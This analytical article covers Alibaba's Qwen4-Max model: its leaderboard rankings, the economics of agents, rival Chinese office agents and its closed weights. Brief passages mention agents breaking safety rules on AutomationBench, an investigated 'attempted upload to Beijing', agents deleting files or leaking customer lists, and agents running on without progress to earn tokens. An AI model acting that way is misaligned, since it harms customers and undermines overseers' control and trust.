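Qwen4-Max did very well in web development, where the models build pages and small applications. On 17 November, 一水 reported that it ranked sixth with a rating of 1750. By 22 November it had fallen to ninth, although its rating had risen to 1751, according to IT之家's weekly report on Arena. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had entered the ranking above it.

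Fable 5.2 ranked first with a rating of 1824. Under the formula, Qwen4-Max would get about 40% of the votes in a direct comparison with Fable 5.2 and 60% against Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was rated 1683. These differences are smaller than the ranks suggest. Qwen4-Max had only 1,797 votes, so its rating had a margin of error of 16 points either way, and its range overlapped with those of the models ranked third to tenth.

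A model's launch-week rank can go out of date within a few months. IT之家 reported that Qwen3.8-Max entered Arena's overall list in August in sixth place, with 1497 points. By 22 November, it was 26th with 1484. It had lost only 13 points, but the models were so close together that even its original rating would no longer have put it in the top ten.

The ranking for agents is more relevant to an AI teammate, and Qwen4-Max did worse there. It entered in 18th place with what Arena calls a net improvement of 7.3%, while Fable 5.2 led with 27.44%. Qwen4-Max was still ahead of two Chinese rivals, Tencent's Hy4 (6.09%) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (3.92%). Its rate of confirmed task success was 8.87%, against 22.91% for Fable 5.2. IT之家 doesn't explain how Arena calculates these percentages, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating how many jobs an agent will finish.

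DesignArena, which also uses Elo ratings, focuses on outputs such as websites, slides and spreadsheets. It ranked Qwen4-Max among the top five for agentic design overall, fourth for slides and fifth for spreadsheets. For spreadsheets, 一水 reports a rise of 30 places and 379 points over Qwen3.7-Max. Under the Elo formula, Qwen4-Max would win about 90% of comparisons with the older model. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max between the two, so the gain spans more than one release.

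Voters favor work that looks good and does what they try first. Their votes are useful for judging slide decks, which are meant to persuade people, and websites, where visitors notice a broken menu. Votes are less reliable for spreadsheets, because a voter may prefer a clear layout without checking the formulas. In the earlier test of market-data workbooks, four of the five files had errors that appeared only after recalculation. A high rank for spreadsheets suggests that people like the ones the model makes, but an accountant would still need to check them.

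### Reports from users

The first user tests were mostly playful. Several people asked for a pelican on a bicycle, a popular informal test of whether a model can draw with code. One user asked Qwen4-Max, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol to draw the pelican delivering food in the rain and liked the atmosphere of the Opus version best. Another preferred Qwen4-Max's relaxed pelican to a more detailed one by Gemini 4 Hydrogen. 一水 also describes a violin playable in a browser and a 3D model of the *Titanic*.

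One user had Qwen4-Max and Opus 5.5 recreate the same scene from *Toy Story* and reported that Qwen4-Max cost about an eleventh as much. Its output price is a little under a quarter of Opus 5.5's, so it must also have used fewer tokens or benefited from a discount. GYIBB mentions temporary discounts of 80% during the day and 92% at night, Beijing time, until 25 November. Tests from those first days may therefore understate the model's regular cost.

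There is much less evidence about ordinary work. One person who tried Qwen4-Max in Alibaba's coding tool found its speed acceptable at the Xhigh setting, though slightly slower than OpenAI's Terra. Another person said the smaller Qwen models were extremely popular with people who run AI on their own computers, but said they knew nobody running Qwen Max. The tests that 一水 collected show what the model can make from a short request, but none involved leaving it to work on a project for a couple of days.

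### Which demonstrations the tests cover

The legal review has the best outside coverage, because Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both run versions of Harvey's benchmark. Artificial Analysis also publishes a misleadingly named Legal Index, which combines five general tests, such as AA-Briefcase and HLE-Diamond, and excludes Harvey's benchmark. A law firm would learn more from the results on Harvey's benchmark.

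The outside tests only partly cover game development. Arena's web-development voters can reward a good browser game, and Artificial Analysis has a test in which agents build interactive 3D experiences. Neither tests whether a model can work in Unreal Engine or finish a game with many levels. The 3D test is also somewhat relevant to Alibaba's work in Blender, but a scene that looks right on a screen may be useless to a machinist. None of these tests has Qwen4-Max program a milling machine, so the only evidence for the reported saving in programming time is still Alibaba's own claim.

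Outside tests cover the coolant search only slightly better. Terminal-Bench-Science includes research tasks that an agent can do on a computer, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 34% suggests they are hard for Chinese models. But a good score wouldn't show that an agent can choose a molecule that a laboratory can make, let alone one that cools a chip.

The outside scores also provide little evidence about conduct. The closest test is AutomationBench, in which agents carry out 657 tasks in business software and get no credit if they break a safety rule. It makes up only 5% of the Intelligence Index, so an agent could break rules often and lose few points. A company that plans to let Qwen4-Max handle customer records unsupervised would need to check the AutomationBench score separately, and how many failures came from broken rules rather than unfinished work.

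## The competition among Chinese companies to sell working agents

Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max as a worker that fits into an office app and runs on Alibaba's cloud. It can't sell the model on test scores alone, because Qwen4-Max is neither the strongest model on the market nor the cheapest for every task. Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot are selling much the same kind of product, largely because a working agent can bring in far more money than a chatbot.

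### Why agents bring in more money

At Qwen4-Max's list prices, Alibaba would earn less than half a cent from a typical chatbot answer, which might take 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. The 400-step job priced earlier at $10.58 brings in about as much as 2,800 such answers. Many people expect a chatbot to be free, whereas a company can compare an agent's bill with wages. If Qwen4-Max really saves seven and a half hours of work by a machine-tool programmer who costs $40 an hour, the company saves $300 and won't worry much about a few dollars' worth of tokens.

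In the quarter to 30 September, revenue at the Alibaba division behind the Qwen models, the Qwen app and QwenWork rose 51% to 4.4 billion yuan (about $660 million), mainly because of demand for agents (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Its adjusted loss tripled from a year earlier to 10.5 billion yuan. Alibaba attributed this to spending on AI and the cost of running the Qwen app, where more use requires more computing but doesn't necessarily bring in more income.

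Alibaba's cloud division increased its revenue by 53% to 61 billion yuan and more than doubled its adjusted profit to 8.8 billion. Agents bring it business for both AI chips, which run the model, and ordinary processors, which mostly handle tool calls such as compiling code or opening a browser. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) attributes a 75% rise in capital spending partly to expected demand for agents, for which the company was buying more of these processors. It also cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Alibaba had 38.1% of China's AI cloud market in 2025.

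Alibaba had been moving in this direction since at least March. According to National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*, managers said token use on the company's model platform had grown sixfold in three months. They expected models as a service to become the cloud division's largest product, and they put the models, apps and platform into one business group because they thought agents required closer integration.

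None of these results include Qwen4-Max. 饶 dates the model's release to September, but Alibaba released it almost seven weeks after the quarter ended. Revenue from "AI-related products" reached 17.9 billion yuan, but it is also a poor measure of demand for agents because it includes sales of computing power that customers use to train their own models. The 51% rise is more direct evidence of that demand, though it comes from a division that lost about 2.4 yuan for every yuan it took in.

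Tencent is more open about the appeal of billing by use. 钛媒体's *腾讯：WorkBuddy近七天年化收入超5亿美元，三季度收入是第二季度的5倍以上* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, compared agents with online games in China. Game companies earned far more once they switched from charging everyone the same price to selling items inside the game, because keen players could spend as much as they liked. An always-on agent could similarly raise a cloud company's revenue by using tokens all night.

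Unlike a player, who may enjoy spending more time in a game, a company wants its work done with as few tokens as possible. Wu Minghui, the head of the Chinese software company 明略科技, told an investment forum in November that businesses now have to work out how many tokens an agent uses per task and what they get in return, according to 东方财富网's *明略科技(2718.HK)吴明辉谈AI投资下半场，算清Agent商业化的Token账* (2026). An agent that keeps working after it has stopped making progress would do badly on that measure, though its seller would earn more.

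### Office agents from Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba

The research firm QuestMobile counted 193 million monthly users of office agents in China in October. Three of the main products belong to companies that already supply much of the country's everyday software:

| Product | Company | Users | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | Tencent | over 10 million a day | over $500 million a year, based on one week in November |
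| Doubao Work | ByteDance | over 8 million a day | over 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) a year, from business customers |
| QwenWork | Alibaba | first in monthly users across devices | 100,000 monthly memberships in half an hour |

Tencent and ByteDance published their own figures within minutes of each other. 钛媒体's *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* reports that ByteDance's came out at 19:57 on 18 November, three minutes before Tencent's earnings call. QuestMobile's ranking, which puts Alibaba first, isn't comparable with these figures, because a product can have more monthly users than a rival but fewer daily users.

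Tencent's WorkBuddy uses 100 trillion tokens a day, or about 10 million per user if it has 10 million daily users. At $500 million in annual revenue, Tencent earns about 1.4 cents per million tokens, less than a fifth of what Alibaba charges for cached input to Qwen4-Max. Most of those tokens probably come from cached text, small models or people who don't pay. A company can therefore report heavy use of its agents while earning little from each task.

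Tencent's own model, Hy4, placed slightly below Qwen4-Max in Arena's ranking of agents, so model quality is probably not the main reason for WorkBuddy's lead in daily users. The subtitle of 钛媒体's *800万对1000万，腾讯字节又在AI办公杠上了* describes the competition as one between existing ecosystems, not products. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, ByteDance owns the workplace app Feishu, and Alibaba has DingTalk. A team has less to explain at the start of a job if the agent already has access to its messages, calendar and files, and it would have to connect all of those again to switch to another company's agent.

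The marketing is similar too. The name "WorkBuddy" suggests roughly the same thing as "teammate", and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called QwenWork an "AI workforce agent" when presenting the June results. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) reports that version 2.0 of QwenWork is meant to serve whole teams and organisations as well as individuals.

Selling these agents takes a lot of human work. 雷峰网 reports that the big companies are putting up street advertising, running training courses and sending their own engineers to customers. Customers probably can't yet hand QwenWork or WorkBuddy a project as they would a new colleague, since they need an engineer to connect the files, write the instructions and decide which jobs suit the agent.

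A narrower agent may be easier to sell. Alibaba's Accio, an AI workspace for companies that trade across borders, had 100,000 paying business customers by the end of September, twice as many as three months earlier, according to 程. Accio's customers all do the same kind of business, so Alibaba can prepare the tools and instructions for them in advance.

### Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu

Moonshot emphasizes openness much more than Alibaba does, and it has no workplace app on the scale of DingTalk. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* is subtitled "Advancing Open Intelligence" and highlights coding, 3D modeling and financial research, all of which Alibaba also demonstrated. Moonshot has its own products for this work, Kimi Work for offices and Kimi Code for programmers.

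TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that anyone could download the model and run it independently. The *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters and Moonshot AI's own licence, so a business would have to read the terms before building a product on the model.

Through Moonshot's API, the model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026). A version that runs two to three times faster costs twice as much. TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) lists cached input at $0.20. At those prices, the 400-step job would cost $21.40, about twice as much as with Qwen4-Max. But in Artificial Analysis's tests, Kimi cost only 13% more per task, which suggests that it uses fewer tokens on a typical job.

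Moonshot also faces allegations that it paid influencers to promote Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership amid paid influencer*. Whether or not the allegations are true, buyers should be wary of enthusiastic posts from a model's first week. Such posts make up much of the evidence from users of Qwen4-Max.

DeepSeek and Zhipu became known abroad mainly through models that anyone could download. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and Zhipu, which now makes GLM-5.3, released GLM-4.5 that July, both under the permissive MIT licence. Any cloud company can host such a model and compete with its developer on price. That helps customers but makes it harder for the developer to earn back the cost of training, especially if the developer has no cloud business or office app.

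### Discounts for working at night

Chinese companies now sell tokens much as they sell consumer goods. 钛媒体's *大模型厂商扎堆天猫，Token成了双11爆款* describes model makers crowding onto Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace, for the November shopping festival and working out discounts for shoppers who spend more. On 2 November, Li Jiaqi, a livestreamer best known for selling cosmetics, sold the 100,000 QwenWork memberships listed in the table. They included about 2 trillion tokens in total, according to *半小时卖出2万亿Token 李佳琦双十一卖千问办公* (叶, 2026).

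That gives each membership 20 million tokens for a month. The 400-step job uses about 60 million, so if every token the model rereads counts against the allowance, it would run out about a third of the way through. The average WorkBuddy user would use it up in two days. These memberships suit someone who wants a few slide decks and spreadsheets, but the allowance is far too small for an always-on agent.

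Developers got a better deal from the launch discounts on Qwen4-Max, which would have cut the cost of the 400-step job from $10.58 to $2.12 by day and $0.85 by night. DeepSeek had also offered a night discount in February 2025, when it cut the price of R1 by 75% between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time. Servers cost almost as much idle as they do in use, so a company gains by filling them at nearly any price above the cost of electricity.

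Agents are well suited to night discounts because they can start a long job at midnight, when few people want to chat. But the discount also encourages customers to leave agents unattended, and a user who is asleep when the first version arrives can't use Live Delivery to catch a misunderstanding until morning. A cautious customer could agree on an early draft in the afternoon and leave the repetitive part for the night.

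### How the Max models opened and closed again

Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, as it had with Qwen3-Max in 2025 and Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026. The only exception in the Max line was Qwen4-Max's immediate predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba released in August 2026. 박 describes that model as the first Max whose weights Alibaba published. Several reports nevertheless presented Qwen4-Max's closed weights as a break with tradition. Stan, for example, wrote that they stayed closed "unlike earlier Qwen flagships".

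The confusion is understandable because Alibaba has used the word "flagship" loosely. When it introduced the Qwen3 family in April 2025, it called the largest open model its flagship, then released Qwen3-Max months later. For years, Alibaba gave away good models but sold access to its best one. It made an exception for Qwen3.8-Max and has returned to the older policy with Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max accepts images and video, but the weights Alibaba released under its own licence handle only text. A company running those weights on its own servers would have an agent that couldn't look at a screenshot of a game or a scanned contract.

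Competition may explain why Alibaba opened the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Moonshot had promised to release the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July, and it did. Alibaba introduced Qwen3.8-Max a week later and told investors in August that it had opened the weights. But when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, Alibaba didn't respond by opening the weights of Qwen4-Max, and its launch post gave no reason. The most likely reason is commercial, since Alibaba Cloud doesn't bill customers who run an open Qwen model on another company's servers.

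Deccan Chronicle reported on launch day that the smaller open Qwen4 models were due "soon", but 박 found no date in the launch post. 程's account of Alibaba's results four days later mentions no new language model except Qwen4-Max. The nearest open substitute is the much smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

### What buyers give up with a closed model

A company that builds its work around Qwen4-Max depends on Alibaba to keep the service running, the price reasonable and the model the same. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, whose users notice when the answers sound different. If the model behind an agent changes halfway through a project, the agent may interpret old instructions differently while nobody is checking its work.

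Companies also replace and retire their models quickly. Alibaba has introduced three Max models since May. Moonshot closed its K2 series to new users at the end of October and plans to retire it by the end of December, according to TrustList. Because Moonshot had published K2's weights, customers with working systems can move them to another host. If Alibaba retires Qwen4-Max, its customers will have to switch models and retest their systems.

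Closed weights also limit outside inspection. Cohere could use its own machines to investigate the attempted upload to Beijing because that model's weights were public. Researchers can test Qwen4-Max only as Alibaba serves it. Open weights let researchers repeat a test on exactly the same model and study what happens inside it, although the model still isn't transparent, since nobody can read its plans from trillions of numbers and the training data usually stays secret.

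Most companies can't realistically run such a model themselves. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 20 AI chips with 141 gigabytes each, and doing any work would require more. The practical advantage is that customers can choose among hosts, including one in their own country.

### Government targets and rules in China

The Chinese government wants companies to use agents. In August 2025, the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which calls for adoption of new intelligent devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets are vague because they combine agents with phones and other devices. The 193 million users QuestMobile counted are about a sixth of China's internet users, so adoption of agents alone is still far below the targets.

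Official targets matter to sellers because the state owns many of China's largest companies. Tencent says that 60% of the country's top 100 companies are WorkBuddy customers. A manager at a state-owned company who has to report progress on AI has a good reason to buy an agent before knowing what work it will do, so sales could grow faster than the amount of useful work agents do.

China's main rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, when the typical product was a chatbot. They make providers responsible for what their services generate, and they require services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Companies that use a model only internally are exempt. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video.

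These rules deal mainly with content, but an agent can do harm without producing any forbidden text. It might delete a folder, order the wrong parts or send a customer list to a supplier. General laws on data protection and cybersecurity cover some of this. For the rest, a customer must rely largely on the contract with Alibaba, so the refusal to guarantee results outside scoped demonstrations matters more than it first appears.

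### Obstacles to selling abroad

Alibaba may not have enough computing power to sell agents everywhere. 饶 reports that Eddie Wu told investors in November that new export controls on computing would affect products and services in 2027, and that Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for building data centers. Wu expected cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45% next year, down from 53% most recently. Alibaba designs its own AI chips, but it doesn't expect its cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028, as the supply of those chips grows.

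A chip shortage would hurt the agent business more than the chatbot business because each agent job needs so much computing. It could also lead Alibaba to reverse its recent price cuts if it didn't have enough chips to serve its customers.

Trust is a harder problem because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and foreign companies can't easily check what a Chinese provider would do if the authorities asked for data. In January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data after the company didn't adequately explain how it handled the data. An agent with access to a company's contracts and email handles far more sensitive material than most chatbots do.

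Open weights are the best answer a Chinese developer has to this objection, because a bank in Frankfurt can run the model on a German server with no connection to China. Alibaba has given up that answer for its best model by keeping Qwen4-Max closed. Moonshot's model has open weights and also scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis' index. For cautious foreign buyers, these advantages could easily outweigh Qwen4-Max's lower token price.

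### Catching up or competing on price

Chinese companies appear to be catching up with American laboratories. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted in October that Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58, and that no open model had come so close before. In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5. Development is also fast. Nusca (2026), in *Is Alibaba’s Qwen3.8-Max China’s next top AI model?*, quotes the data scientist Mehul Gupta as saying that the pace of Qwen releases was "starting to look ridiculous".

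The gap looks much larger on other tests, including the current version of Artificial Analysis' index. On ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild whole programs, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* reports a score of 31.5, against 65.0 for a commercial rival. ProgramBench is closer than Terminal-Bench to the work of a teammate that finishes whole projects, so the Chinese models may be furthest behind on the work that Alibaba and Moonshot are advertising.

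Price lists only partly support the claim that Chinese companies compete mainly on price. Moonshot's Kimi costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max costs even less. Moonshot and Alibaba both cut their prices this autumn. But OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol as Moonshot does for Kimi, and Sol cost less per finished task than either Chinese model.

Alibaba doesn't have to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic in mainland China, because neither offers its models there. Its rivals are Tencent and ByteDance, which can match its discounts and have just as many ways to offer agents to office workers. Qwen4-Max may gain more customers in China from being included in DingTalk than from any of the launch demonstrations.
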